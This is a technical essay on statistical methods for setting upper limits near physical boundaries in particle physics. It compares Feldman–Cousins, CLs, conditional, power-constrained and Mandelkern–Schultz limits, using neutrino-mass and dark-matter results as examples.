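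### Two measurements of the neutrino's mass

The same effect can give a less precise experiment a lower upper limit than a more precise one. Experiments at Mainz in Germany and Troitsk in Russia estimated the squared mass of the electron antineutrino from the energies of electrons emitted by decaying tritium, and both estimates were negative. *Neutrino mass limit from tritium beta decay* (2009) compares their precision by taking the square root of twice the standard deviation of each squared-mass estimate, regardless of the estimate's value. This gives 2.46 electronvolts (eV) for Mainz and 2.53 eV for Troitsk, so Mainz was slightly more precise. But the published 95% upper limits were 2.3 eV for Mainz and 2.05 eV for Troitsk. Troitsk's limit was lower because its estimate was 0.7 standard deviations below zero, further than Mainz's.

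As an estimate becomes more negative, the Feldman–Cousins limit gets tighter, but an undetected experimental error also becomes more likely. *Final Results from phase II of the Mainz Neutrino Mass Search* calls this tightening "a dubious gift of the unified approach", Feldman and Cousins's name for their method, even though Mainz's own limit benefited a little. The Mainz team still published the Feldman–Cousins limit, partly because the Particle Data Group recommended the method.

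The worry about errors was reasonable, because Troitsk's spectrum had an unexplained small structure near its upper end, and the team had to correct for it to get its 2003 limit. Aseev, Belesev and colleagues (2011) later reanalysed all the data from 1994 to 2004 in *An upper limit on electron antineutrino mass from Troitsk experiment*, discarding runs with unstable or unclear conditions. Their new estimate of the squared mass was −0.67 ± 2.53 eV², which is 0.26 standard deviations below zero. For such a result, Feldman and Cousins's 95% table gives an upper limit of about 1.7 standard deviations, which is 4.3 eV² for the squared mass, or about 2.07 eV for the mass. The team reported 2.05 eV, along with a Bayesian limit of 2.12 eV and a "sensitivity limit" of 2.2 eV, the limit that an estimate of exactly zero would give.

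These three numbers differ by only 7%, so the choice of method hardly matters here. The standard error had fallen by about a fifth since the earlier Troitsk result, from 3.2 to 2.53 eV², but the Feldman–Cousins limit was still 2.05 eV, because the new estimate was closer to zero, which raised the limit by almost as much as the better precision lowered it. With a flat prior on the squared mass, the older result would have given a limit of about 2.23 eV, so the Bayesian limit did improve. The sensitivity limit improved most, from about 2.5 to 2.2 eV. *Confidence intervals with a priori parameter bounds* (2014) recommends comparing experiments by their sensitivity limits, and on that basis ranks the reanalysed Troitsk data above Mainz. Newer experiments have set much tighter limits than either.

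### Feldman and Cousins's reply

Feldman and Cousins anticipated the complaint in their original paper. They ask why an experiment should claim credit for expected background when it plainly had none, and why a well-designed experiment without background should report a higher limit than a worse one that was lucky. They attribute these questions to a natural wish to read a confidence interval as a statement about the probability of a signal. Higher expected background makes a count of zero less probable for every value of s, and the falling limit reflects this.

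They still thought that readers needed more information. An experiment that counts fewer events than its expected background should report its sensitivity along with its limit. They define sensitivity as the mean upper limit that many such experiments would get with the same expected background and no signal. *Sense and sensitivity of double beta decay experiments* (2010), which calls the method the "de facto" standard among frequentist approaches, writes the calculation as

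S(b) = Σ P(n | s = 0) U(n, b), with the sum running over all counts n,

where U(n, b) is the upper limit for n events and an expected background of b. For b = 3, a count of zero contributes 0.050 × 1.08, a count of one contributes 0.149 × 1.88, and so on, to a total of 4.42. Without background the count is always zero if there is no signal, so the sensitivity is 2.44.

This answers one version of the complaint well. *Open statistical issues in particle physics* describes a graduate student who works hard to remove an expected background of three events. The experiment then observes no events, and the limit is 2.44, whereas it would have been 1.08 without the student's work. But before seeing the data, the student could expect the work to lower the average limit from 4.42 to 2.44. The paper adds that a count of zero is a special case, because stricter selection usually removes observed events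 too. If the experiment had observed three background events and the student's work had removed them all, the limit would have fallen from 4.42 to 2.44.

The charge of misreading is also partly fair, since Astone and Pizzella do argue from Bayes' theorem. But *Setting Confidence Belts* gets its preferred limit of 2.3 without a prior, by finding which signals would produce no signal events with a probability of 10% or less. That calculation uses the probability of data given a signal. The disagreement is about whether to take account of the background that actually occurred, which the distinction between the two kinds of probability doesn't settle.

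Coverage does not require the limit to fall so far either. *Treatment of the background error in the statistical analysis of Poisson processes* points out that a tight limit from a low count reflects fewer background events than expected, not a sensitive experiment. It discusses another ordering rule that keeps the correct coverage and the automatic switch to two-sided intervals, but makes the limit depend less on the expected background. When the count is no higher than that background, the rule's limits agree reasonably well with Bayesian ones. The low limit for KARMEN therefore comes partly from Feldman and Cousins's choice of ordering rule, so they cannot attribute all of it to the meaning of a confidence interval.

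Reporting the sensitivity is good advice, and KARMEN followed it. Armbruster, Blair and colleagues, in *Upper limits for neutrino oscillations ν̄μ→ν̄e from muon decay at rest*, gave both the limit and the sensitivity for the final data. The two are close, which suggests that luck played little part. A large gap is a warning. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) considers an experiment that expects five background events and sees none. Its limit is 0.98 and its sensitivity is 5.18. The probability of such a low count is below 1%, so a test of fit would also indicate a problem. In the paper's other example, nine events are expected and five are seen, which gives a limit of 2.38 and a sensitivity of 6.49. A count that low has a probability of 12% without a signal, so this kind of gap is common even when nothing is wrong with the experiment.

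The advice doesn't cover what the reader should do about the gap. KARMEN's 1998 limit of 0.0013 would have excluded a theory that predicted a mixing parameter of 0.0015, but the limits from 1999 and 2001 would not have. A theorist could have seen from the 1998 sensitivity of 0.0054 that the exclusion owed a lot to luck, but not whether to abandon the theory. For decisions like that, Feldman and Cousins recommend Bayesian reasoning with the scientist's own prior. They think the search for a prior that represents ignorance is misguided.

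## Should background that did not occur affect the limit?

Some critics of the Feldman–Cousins method think that a count of zero should give the same limit whether the experimenter expected no background (2.44) or three background events (1.08). Their argument has four steps:

1. Every event is either signal or background, so a count of zero means that there were no events of either kind.
2. Signal and background events occur independently, and the background rate does not depend on the signal mean s. The absence of background therefore tells us nothing about s.
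3. That leaves the absence of signal events, which has a probability of e^(−s) whatever the expected background b.
4. Two experiments with the same evidence about s should report the same limit.

Woodroofe, one of the statisticians who answered Mandelkern, had made this argument in 1999 with the physicist Byron Roe. Their paper, *Improved Probability Method for Estimating Signal in the Presence of Background*, compares a zero count to two separate experiments, one on the background and one on the signal. Anyone who knows the result of the signal experiment does not need the result of the background experiment.

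Zech describes a man who has apple and pear trees in his garden and wants to know how many apples fall each night. At dawn he sees no fruit on the grass and concludes, with 90% confidence, that the average is below 2.3 apples. His wife, a classical statistician, tells him to subtract the pears he expected, which lowers the limit. Once it is light enough to tell apples from pears, there is no longer any background to subtract, so the limit goes back up, even though there is still no fruit on the grass.

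He also gives a more practical example, in which the experimenters with the limit of 1.08 double the flux, eliminate the background and again see nothing. Their new limit is 2.44/2 = 1.22 in the original units, which is weaker than before.

### Where frequentists disagree

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The probability of a zero count is e^(−s) × e^(−b), and the second factor is the same for every s. The fourth step is a version of the likelihood principle, which holds that two results carry the same information about a parameter if their likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. Neyman's construction does not satisfy this principle.

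A frequentist has to decide, before seeing the data, which counts would rule out a value such as s = 2. If b = 3, the mean total count is 5, and counts of zero and one have a combined probability of 4%, so a 90% method can leave both out of the acceptance region. If b = 0, a zero count alone has a probability of 13.5%, so the method has to include it. The expected background matters because it determines how probable a zero count was.

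In *Frequentist and Bayesian confidence intervals*, Zech gives the Bayesian objection to this, which is that the probability of data nobody observed should not matter. Frequentists answer that coverage is a claim about all the results the experiment could have given, so it must take those data into account. Feldman and Cousins charge that such complaints misread the interval as a Bayesian one. Zech rejects this because he sees nothing Bayesian in asking that measurements with the same information give the same result.

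However, the fourth step is compatible with the coverage requirement. The requirement is a minimum, and a method that reports a limit of 2.30 whenever the count is zero can still meet it. Such a method covers small signals more often than required, and the dispute is largely about whether that is a fault.

### Conditioning on the background

Roe and Woodroofe wanted a frequentist method consistent with the zero-count argument. Statisticians call a quantity ancillary if its distribution does not depend on the unknown parameter, and the number of background events is ancillary. The conventional advice is to condition on an ancillary quantity where possible, which means calculating probabilities only over experiments that share its observed value. When n = 0, the experimenter knows that the number of background events was zero.

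When n is above zero, the experimenter knows only that there were at most n background events. Roe and Woodroofe condition on this fact. Suppose b = 3 and the experiment records one event. If s = 2, the probability of recording at most one event is 4.0%, which would normally be grounds for rejecting s = 2. But the probability of at most one background event is only 19.9%, so much of the improbability comes from an unusually low background count, which doesn't depend on s. Among experiments with at most one background event, the probability of recording at most one event in total is 4.0/19.9, or 20%, so Roe and Woodroofe see no reason to reject s = 2.

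Their full method repeats the Feldman–Cousins calculation with conditional probabilities of this kind. For a zero count, the condition removes the background altogether, and the calculation becomes the one for b = 0, with a limit of 2.44. (Roe and Woodroofe print 2.42, a small numerical difference.) These are the 90% intervals for b = 3:

| Events seen | Feldman–Cousins | Roe and Woodroofe |
|---|---|---|
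| 0 | 0 to 1.08 | 0 to 2.42 |
| 1 | 0 to 1.88 | 0 to 2.94 |
| 3 | 0 to 4.42 | 0 to 4.78 |
| 6 | 0.15 to 8.47 | 0.42 to 8.40 |
| 10 | 2.63 to 13.5 | 2.64 to 13.46 |

The methods agree for high counts, where the condition excludes very little. For KARMEN's zero count, the higher limit allows the 1.0 to 1.5 signal events that physicists expected from LSND's result.

But the new intervals no longer have 90% coverage over all experiments. With b = 3, the interval for six events starts at 0.42, and the intervals for higher counts start higher. If the true signal is just below 0.42, the interval contains it only when the count is five or less, which has a probability of 87%. With b = 10, coverage falls to about 78% near s = 0.14. Mandelkern and Schultz proposed a correction to restore coverage.

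The problem is worse in the Gaussian model. In *Application of Conditioning to the Gaussian-with-Boundary Problem in the Unified Approach*, Cousins (2000) writes the measurement as x = μ + ε, where ε is the noise. Because μ cannot be negative, an experimenter who measures −1.2 knows that the noise was −1.2 or lower. Conditioning on this raises the upper limit from 0.70 to 1.07, as Roe and Woodroofe would want. But it also raises the lower end of the interval, which now excludes zero for every positive x. For x = 0.5, the interval is 0.06 to 1.98, compared with 0 to 2.14 for Feldman–Cousins. If μ = 0, half of all experiments measure a positive x, so half of these nominal 90% intervals miss the true value.

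Cousins was surprised by the low coverage, because each interval has 90% coverage among the experiments that satisfy its own condition. He traced the problem to conditioning on an inequality. Every experiment with noise below −1 also has noise below zero, so the groups overlap, and 90% coverage within each group does not produce 90% coverage overall. Ordinary conditioning avoids this by dividing experiments into groups that do not overlap. Roe and Woodroofe had acknowledged that their method went beyond the established precedents when n is above zero.

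They later accepted Cousins's point. *Setting Confidence Belts*, their next paper, says that the method seemed to need their own upper limit and the Feldman–Cousins lower limit. It instead recommends Bayesian intervals with a flat prior, which avoid the inflated lower limit.

### Zech's formula and CLs

Zech had proposed a simpler solution in 1989, for upper limits only. He divided the probability of so low a count with a signal by the same probability without one:

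P(N ≤ n | s) / P(N ≤ n | s = 0),

where N is the count in a repeated experiment and n is the observed count. The 90% upper limit is the value of s at which this ratio falls to 0.1. Roe and Woodroofe's 20% for s = 2 is an example of the ratio.

For a zero count the ratio is e^(−s), so the limit is 2.30 whatever the background. For one event it is

(1 + s/(1 + b)) e^(−s),

which gives a limit of 3.89 without background, 2.84 for b = 3 and 2.51 for b = 10. The more background the experimenter expected, the more likely it is that the single event was background, and the closer the limit gets to the value for no signal events. It never falls below 2.30. The expected background still matters here, but only because nobody knows where the event came from.

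Physicists searching for the Higgs boson at LEP, an electron–positron collider at CERN, arrived at the same ratio in a different way in the 1990s. Cowan (2011), in *Discovery and limits*, calls the problem they faced "spurious exclusion". A standard 95% limit excludes a true hypothesis in 5% of experiments. If a signal is so weak that the experiment can barely distinguish it from no signal, the limit also excludes that signal about 5% of the time when it is absent. A search could therefore rule out a Higgs boson with a mass of 1,000 TeV, far beyond anything it could detect.

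Alex Read and others dealt with this by dividing by the probability without a signal, and called the ratio CLs. It is close to one when the signal makes little difference to the data, so the method does not exclude signals that the experiment cannot detect. CLs also works for searches that use more than a single count. The analyst ranks outcomes by the ratio of their probability with signal and background to their probability with background alone. In a simple counting experiment this ratio rises with n, so ranking by the ratio is the same as ranking by the count, and CLs reduces to Zech's formula. Read's *Presentation of Search Results* recommends CLs for excluding signals and the Feldman–Cousins method for measuring established ones.

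In the Gaussian model, write Φ(z) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The ratio is then

CLs(μ) = Φ(x − μ) / Φ(x).

The standard 90% limit for x = −1.2 was only 0.08. The probability of a result that low is 11.5% if μ = 0 and 10.0% if μ = 0.08. The standard method starts excluding values at μ = 0.08 because the probability there has fallen to 10%, even though the result is almost as improbable without any signal. The CLs ratio is 0.87 at μ = 0.08. It falls to 0.1 at μ = 1.07, where the probability of a result that low is 1.15%, a tenth of 11.5%, so the CLs limit is 1.07.

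### Why CLs gives the flat-prior limit

The 90% credible limit with a flat prior is also 1.07 for x = −1.2. The two methods agree for every x, and the proof takes only a line. Write φ for the Gaussian density. With a flat prior on μ ≥ 0, the posterior probability that μ is above some value u is

P(μ > u | x) = ∫ᵤ^∞ φ(x − μ) dμ / ∫₀^∞ φ(x − μ) dμ = Φ(x − u) / Φ(x).

The right-hand side is the CLs ratio at μ = u. A Bayesian sets the left-hand side to 0.1 to find the upper limit, and a CLs user sets the right-hand side to 0.1, so they get the same u.

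The counting model works the same way. With a flat prior on s, the posterior probability that s is above u is the integral of e^(−t) tⁿ / n! over t from u + b upward, divided by the same integral from b upward. These integrals equal the probabilities of n or fewer events for means of u + b and b, by the same identity that made the two kinds of limit agree without background. The posterior probability is therefore P(N ≤ n | s = u) / P(N ≤ n | s = 0), which is Zech's ratio.

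Read called the agreement a coincidence, but *Setting Confidence Belts* suggests a deeper connection. Demortier and Lyons (2014) give a general condition for the agreement in *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics*. For every possible limit u, the prior-weighted likelihood above u must equal the probability of a result as low as the one observed if u were the true value. A flat prior meets this condition in the Poisson model and in any continuous model where changing the parameter only shifts the distribution of the data.

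In other models, the prior that reproduces the CLs limit may not be flat in the parameter that the experimenter reports. Suppose an atom with an unknown decay rate r decays after a time t. A long wait is evidence against a high rate, so the CLs ratio is the probability of waiting at least t, which is e^(−rt). This gives a 90% upper limit of 2.30/t, whereas a flat prior on r gives 3.89/t. The prior that reproduces the CLs limit is 1/r, which is flat in the logarithm of r. The two limits agree because changing the rate only shifts the distribution of the logarithm of the waiting time.

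### Objections to CLs

CLs limits cover the true value more often than stated. In the Gaussian model, the limit misses μ when x falls below some cutoff x*, at which Φ(x* − μ) = 0.1 × Φ(x*). The left-hand side is the probability of a miss, so the miss rate is 10% multiplied by a number less than one. For a small signal that number can be tiny:

| True μ | Coverage of the standard 90% limit | Coverage of the 90% CLs limit |
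|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 90% | 93.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 90.5% |

In the counting model, the limit is never below 2.30, so coverage is 100% for every smaller signal. The physicist Virgil Highland objected to this excess coverage in Zech's formula, because a strict Neyman construction overcovers only as much as whole-number counts require. Zech agreed that his limits overcover by more than that, but replied that he had never claimed anything about their coverage.

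Excess coverage makes it harder to exclude theories that are wrong. Suppose b = 3, there is no signal, and a theory predicts a mean of 2.5 signal events. The standard limit excludes the theory if the experiment records two events or fewer, which happens 42% of the time. The Feldman–Cousins limit excludes it at one event or none, which happens 20% of the time, and the CLs limit excludes it only at zero events, which happens 5% of the time. The gap depends on the prediction. If the theory predicted a mean of 3 signal events instead, the Feldman–Cousins and CLs limits would both exclude it 20% of the time.

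Demortier and Lyons describe this conservatism as a trade-off for protection against excluding signals to which the experiment has little or no sensitivity. They add that professional statisticians do not worry about such exclusions, although particle physicists find them unsatisfactory. The table shows that most of the excess coverage of CLs occurs at small signals, where the protection matters, and that almost none remains by μ = 3.

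The probability in the denominator of CLs is at most one, so CLs can exclude a value only if the standard limit excludes it too. CLs limits therefore have at least the stated coverage. This also explains the numerical finding in *Expected Coverage of Bayesian Confidence Intervals for the Mean* that upper limits from a flat prior have at least the stated coverage at any background.

Porter objects for a different reason. He wants intervals only to describe the measurement, and he thinks CLs goes beyond description because its purpose is to avoid incorrect statements about the true value. He prefers the standard limit because he wants the interval to show when the data fit every allowed signal badly. But if an experimenter publishes n and b along with a CLs limit, readers can see the bad fit from those numbers.

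The 90% in a CLs limit is also harder to interpret. The limit is usually correct in more than 90% of experiments, and CLs, a ratio of two tail probabilities, is not generally the probability of any single event.

In the counting model, though, Roe and Woodroofe showed that the ratio does have a direct meaning. It is the probability of recording n events or fewer given that the background contributed no more than n, because a total of at most n events requires at most n background events. The same holds for noise in the Gaussian model. Cousins's criticism that the group of experiments changes with the result applies to this interpretation too. However, the overlap between groups is less harmful for CLs upper limits, which can only cover too often, than for the two-sided intervals, which it made cover too rarely.

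Bayesians who accept a flat prior have a simpler reading, because in both standard models the limit has a 90% posterior probability of being above the true signal. Murray (2000), in *CERN Higgs searches*, a talk defending CLs at the Fermilab workshop, argued that a limit had to satisfy both Bayesians and frequentists because it had to be acceptable to the whole community. A physicist who rejects both the flat prior and the conditional probability can still use a CLs limit as a frequentist bound, but has to accept that its actual coverage varies with the unknown signal.

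## Should an upper limit be allowed to fall below the experiment's sensitivity?

Feldman–Cousins and CLs limits are never empty, but both keep tightening as a result falls further below zero. Some physicists think a limit should stop tightening once it reaches the experiment's sensitivity, which here means the median limit the experiment would set if there were no signal. In the Gaussian model, the median result without a signal is x = 0, so the 90% sensitivity is 1.28 for standard upper limits and 1.64 for the Feldman–Cousins method.

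### Replacing negative estimates with zero

In *The Statistical Analysis of Gaussian and Poisson Signals Near Physical Boundaries*, Mandelkern and Schultz estimate μ by max(x, 0), the allowed value that makes the result most probable. They then apply Neyman's construction to this estimate instead of to x. S. Ciampolillo had proposed the same idea in 1998. Every negative x gives an estimate of zero and therefore the same interval.

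Physicist X, who flip-flopped, also replaced negative results with zero but kept using limits designed for x. Mandelkern and Schultz work out new acceptance regions, which keeps their coverage at 90%. For μ = 1, the central region for x runs from −0.64 to 2.64, so it contains some negative results and leaves out others. Mandelkern and Schultz count all negative results as the same outcome, so their region must contain all of them or none. They include them all and end the region at 2.28, so that it holds exactly 90% of the probability. For μ above 1.64, the central region contains no negative results, and they leave it unchanged.

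| x | Mandelkern–Schultz interval | Feldman–Cousins interval |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 to 1.64 | 0 to 0.26 |
| −1 | 0 to 1.64 | 0 to 0.81 |
| 0 | 0 to 1.64 | 0 to 1.64 |
| 1 | 0 to 2.64 | 0 to 2.64 |
| 2 | 0.72 to 3.64 | 0.58 to 3.64 |
| 3 | 1.64 to 4.64 | 1.37 to 4.64 |

The upper ends of the intervals differ only for negative x. The new regions include more low results, so they must leave out more high ones, which raises the lower ends at x = 2 and x = 3.

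Alexey Lokhov and Fyodor Tkachov derived the same Gaussian intervals in a different way in *Confidence intervals with a priori parameter bounds*. Neyman's construction lets the analyst shift the acceptance region for each μ left or right, as long as it keeps 90% of the probability. Lokhov and Tkachov shift the regions until all results below zero give the same interval. Their derivation works with any estimator, such as least squares, not only maximum likelihood. The KATRIN tritium experiment uses their construction in *Direct neutrino-mass measurement based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (Aker, Batzler and colleagues, 2024).

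Lokhov and Tkachov illustrate the advantage of their limit with two analyses of the Mainz neutrino data, which gave squared masses of −1.2 and −0.6 eV², each with an uncertainty of 3.04 eV². The Mainz team considered the −0.6 eV² estimate more reliable. The 95% Feldman–Cousins upper limit on the mass is 2.2 eV for the less reliable estimate and 2.3 eV for the more reliable one. The Lokhov–Tkachov limit is 2.4 eV for both.

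In the counting model, the Mandelkern–Schultz and Lokhov–Tkachov methods both treat every count up to b as an estimate of zero. For b = 3, the Mandelkern–Schultz limit is 4.69 for any count from zero to three. Lokhov and Tkachov get 4.76 because they divide the whole-number probabilities slightly differently.

Whole-number counts weaken the main benefit that Lokhov and Tkachov claim for their method, direct comparison between experiments. A low count gets the limit for the largest whole number not above the background b, and that limit drops as b rises towards the next whole number. In their table, a zero count gives 4.76 for b = 3 but 4.26 for b = 3.5, so the experiment with more background gets the better limit. Mandelkern and Schultz's limit has the same defect, although they say it rises with background at a fixed count. It is 3.4 for b = 2.8 and 4.69 for b = 3, and then starts to fall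 again.

### Requiring a minimum chance of exclusion

Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2011), in *Power-Constrained Limits*, left the standard limit alone and added a condition. They exclude a value μ only if the standard limit excludes it and the experiment had at least a chosen chance of excluding it when there is no signal. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. For the standard 90% limit in the Gaussian model it is

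M₀(μ) = P(x + 1.28 < μ | no signal) = Φ(μ − 1.28).

Setting this equal to the threshold M gives the smallest value that the experiment may exclude:

μ_min = 1.28 + Φ⁻¹(M),

where Φ⁻¹(M) is the number z for which Φ(z) = M. A threshold of 16% corresponds to z = −1 and gives a floor of 0.28. A threshold of 50% corresponds to z = 0 and gives a floor of 1.28, which is the sensitivity. The published limit is x + 1.28 or the floor, whichever is larger.

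Coverage cannot fall below 90%, because the condition only adds values to the interval. Coverage is 100% for values below the floor and exactly 90% for values above it. Cowan and colleagues prefer this to CLs, whose coverage varies continuously with the unknown signal and is seldom reported. *The Bayes factor surface for searches for new physics* (2024) points out another difference: power depends on the experiment's design and not on the data. An experimenter can therefore calculate the floor in advance, at least when the background is known.

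The threshold makes a large difference to the 90% limit:

| x | 16% threshold | 50% threshold | Feldman–Cousins | CLs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| −1 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| −3 | 0.28 | 1.28 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

At x = −1, the 16% threshold has no effect yet, and the power-constrained limit is much tighter than the Feldman–Cousins or CLs limit. Lokhov and Tkachov complain that power-constrained limits still shrink for negative results. This is true for a 16% threshold but not for a 50% threshold. With the 16% threshold, the limit falls by one standard deviation before it reaches its minimum.

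They also complain that the method covers small signals too often. Their own one-sided construction has the same upper limits as the 50% threshold, but it covers every signal exactly 90% of the time because the interval's lower end rises above zero once x exceeds 1.28. For x = 2 the interval is 0.72 to 3.28. The lower end never goes above 1.28, so x = 10 gives the odd interval 1.28 to 11.28.

### Choosing the threshold

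Cowan and colleagues recommended a power threshold of 16% because it allows for downward fluctuations of up to one standard deviation. They called 50% "too extreme" because it would change the limit in half of all experiments without a signal. They were considering 95% limits, which exclude a true value 5% of the time. A power of 16% is about three times that rate, but only slightly above the 10% rate for 90% limits. They suggested that a somewhat higher threshold might suit 90% limits.

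ATLAS, one of the two general-purpose experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, used a 16% threshold in its Higgs searches in 2011 but had moved to 50% by July. Cousins (2011), in *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits*, pointed out that a 50% threshold reproduces an old method that physicists had abandoned, in which they replaced a negative x with zero and added the usual amount. He saw no reason to return to it. The collider experiments eventually settled on CLs.

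Power constraints lasted longer in searches for dark matter, where experiments look for rare collisions in large tanks of liquid xenon. LUX used a power threshold of 50% for its first limit and 16% for a later one, and PandaX-II and XENON1T also used 16%. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (Baxter, Bloch and colleagues, 2021) reports that using the 16% threshold for LUX's first result would have changed the limit by a factor of about two.

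Baxter and colleagues, members of a dozen dark-matter collaborations, recommended that everyone use Feldman–Cousins-style intervals with a power constraint, which they found simpler than CLs. They rejected a 50% power threshold, which would put the floor at the median limit. Limits from searches for such rare events typically vary by a factor of two around the median, and this floor would prevent experiments from excluding much of that range. They chose 32%, and *Snowmass2021 Cosmic Frontier* (2022), a planning document for the field, endorsed this number.

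But their 32% was the chance of excluding zero when there is a signal, whereas Cowan and colleagues had used the chance of excluding a signal when there is none. These two kinds of power are equal for standard upper limits in the Gaussian model, but not for Feldman–Cousins intervals. If the 32% is the chance of excluding zero, the floor is 0.81, which is the Feldman–Cousins limit for x = −1. If it is the chance of excluding the signal, the floor is 1.21.

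Aprile, Abe and colleagues (2023), in *First Dark Matter Search with Nuclear Recoils from the XENONnT Experiment*, called the earlier definition a mistake and used a threshold of 50%, which they described as very conservative. This keeps their limit at or above the median unconstrained limit. They also plotted the unconstrained limit, as Cowan and colleagues had advised, and redrew XENON1T's older limit with the same constraint for comparison.

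No calculation can settle the threshold, and Lokhov and Tkachov are right that most values have no obvious interpretation. A threshold of 50% does have a simple one, which is that no experiment may claim a limit better than its median sensitivity. But half of all experiments without a signal then publish a number that they could have calculated before taking any data.

### Giunti's argument from power

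Carlo Giunti also thought the Feldman–Cousins limits were too tight at low counts, but he changed the ordering rule instead of adding a floor. Feldman and Cousins divide the probability of n events by its largest possible value, which it reaches at s_best. Giunti divides by the probability of n at s_mean, the average of s over the posterior with a flat prior:

R(n) = P(n | s) / P(n | s_mean).

The prior affects only the order in which outcomes enter the acceptance region, so coverage is still at least 90%. For a count of zero, s_best is 0 but s_mean is 1, so R rises by a factor of 2.7. For a count of eight with b = 3, R rises by only 6%. Low counts therefore enter the acceptance regions earlier, and the upper limit for a zero count rises from 1.08 to about 1.8. The upper limit still falls as the count falls, but less steeply.

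Giunti and Laveder (2000), in *The Power of Confidence Intervals*, compared these methods by their chance of rejecting false values. We can see what they found by asking how often each Gaussian method excludes μ = 1 when the true value is something else:

| True μ | Central intervals | Feldman–Cousins | Mandelkern–Schultz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 29% | 39% |

Giunti's ordering comes between Feldman–Cousins and Mandelkern–Schultz on both counts. Giunti and Laveder consider the Mandelkern–Schultz intervals the most reliable. In their view, an experiment that cannot distinguish a small signal from none should not exclude the small signal, so low power in the first row is desirable. High power in the second row is also desirable, because the purpose of a search is to find signals.

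This is reasonable for signals far below the sensitivity, but μ = 1 is a full standard deviation from zero. A physicist testing a theory that predicts μ = 1 would give up nearly all chance of ruling it out. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether the experiment is mainly meant to find signals or to exclude theories.

### Is the discarded information trustworthy?

The main objection to a floor is that it discards evidence. As Gleser showed, the likelihood favours small values of μ more strongly as x becomes more negative, so a constant limit does not use everything the model implies. Cousins repeats this objection and, like Casella, recommends a richer model to anyone unhappy with the tight limits.

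Lokhov and Tkachov answer that very negative results are the most likely to come from an unknown experimental error. Mandelkern and Schultz's own example supports this. A tritium experiment measured a squared neutrino mass of −22 ± 4.8 eV², which is 4.6 standard deviations below zero. Chance alone would produce such a result about twice in a million experiments. The 68% Feldman–Cousins interval ends at about 0.1 eV², which is not credible. The Mandelkern–Schultz interval ends at 4.8 eV², which is more sensible, but a result of exactly zero would give the same interval, so a reader who sees only the interval would not suspect that anything was wrong.

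How much protection a floor gives depends on the direction of the error. When μ = 1 and the instrument reads one standard deviation too low, Feldman–Cousins coverage falls to 76%, while Mandelkern–Schultz coverage rises to 99%. If the instrument reads one standard deviation too high, coverage is 71% for Feldman–Cousins and only 61% for Mandelkern–Schultz, because Mandelkern–Schultz moves its acceptance regions towards low results. The floor also gives no protection when μ is above it. For μ = 2 the two methods have the same acceptance region, and an instrument that reads too low reduces the coverage of both to 74%.

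The reply is even weaker in the counting model. The shape of the likelihood for a zero count does not depend on b, so a mistake in b cannot distort the inference about s. Only a mistake about the signal, such as a detector that misses more events than expected, could do that. Yet the Mandelkern–Schultz limit is 4.69 for a zero count, the same as for a count of three. If s were 4.69, the probability of no signal events would be 0.9%. The floor therefore discards good evidence that the CLs limit of 2.30 retains.

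A floor therefore makes the most sense for a Gaussian measurement with poorly understood errors, provided the experimenter also publishes x. It is hard to justify for low counts with a well-measured efficiency.

### The limits compared

The table gives 90% upper limits for b = 3 and omits Roe and Woodroofe's conditional intervals, which lack coverage. The values for Giunti's method come from his ordering rule alone; Mandelkern and Schultz quote 1.86 for his limit at n = 0. Mandelkern's later review lists the empty classical interval as 0. Excluding empty intervals, the limits differ by a factor of five at n = 0 but by less than a third at n = 3.

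| Method | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard upper limit | none | 0.89 | 2.32 | 3.68 |
| Standard, 16% power threshold | 0.89 | 0.89 | 2.32 | 3.68 |
| Feldman–Cousins | 1.08 | 1.88 | 3.04 | 4.42 |
| Giunti's ordering | 1.82 | 2.42 | 3.52 | 4.76 |
| CLs, or flat prior | 2.30 | 2.84 | 3.52 | 4.36 |
| Standard, 50% power threshold | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Lokhov–Tkachov, one-sided | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
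| Feldman–Cousins, 50% power threshold | 4.42 | 4.42 | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| Mandelkern–Schultz | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Lokhov–Tkachov, two-sided | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.76 | 4.76 |

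## Does a coverage guarantee still mean anything once the data are known?

Before an experiment, the standard 90% upper limit has a 90% chance of being at or above the true value. Afterwards, the result may show that this particular limit is less trustworthy than that. In the extreme case, the interval is empty and therefore certainly wrong, but limits that look normal can have the same problem.

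Ronald Fisher, Neyman's rival, turned this into a general objection in 1956. He thought that a probability applies to a particular case only if the case does not belong to a recognisable subset in which the probability is different. He used this idea to criticise B. L. Welch's test, which compares the averages of two groups that may have different spreads. When the two observed spreads are equal, the test rejects a true hypothesis more often than its stated error rate implies. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* traces how statisticians developed Fisher's idea.

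Fisher had no general method for finding such subsets. Buehler's *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (1959) framed the search as a betting game.

### Betting against an upper limit

Cousins applied Buehler's game to the bounded Gaussian model in 2011. Peter publishes confidence limits, and Paula may bet against any of them. If Peter publishes 90% limits, he should be willing to offer her odds of nine to one, so that she wins nine units if a limit misses the true value and loses one if it doesn't. Paula sees the same data as Peter and knows no more about μ than he does. If she had to bet every time, she would break even, so she can profit only by choosing when to bet.

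Suppose she bets whenever x is negative. Peter's limit, x + 1.28, misses μ if x is below μ − 1.28, which happens in 10% of experiments. If μ is 1.28 or less, all of these misses occur at negative x. The probability of a negative x is Φ(−μ), so the coverage among negative results is

P(limit contains μ | x < 0) = 1 − 0.1/Φ(−μ).

If μ is above 1.28, every negative result gives a limit that is too low, and coverage is zero. Since μ cannot be negative, Φ(−μ) is at most 0.5 and the coverage is at most 80%:

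| True μ | Experiments with x < 0 | Coverage when x < 0 | Paula's average gain per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 68% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 16% | 37% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2% | 0% | 9.0 |

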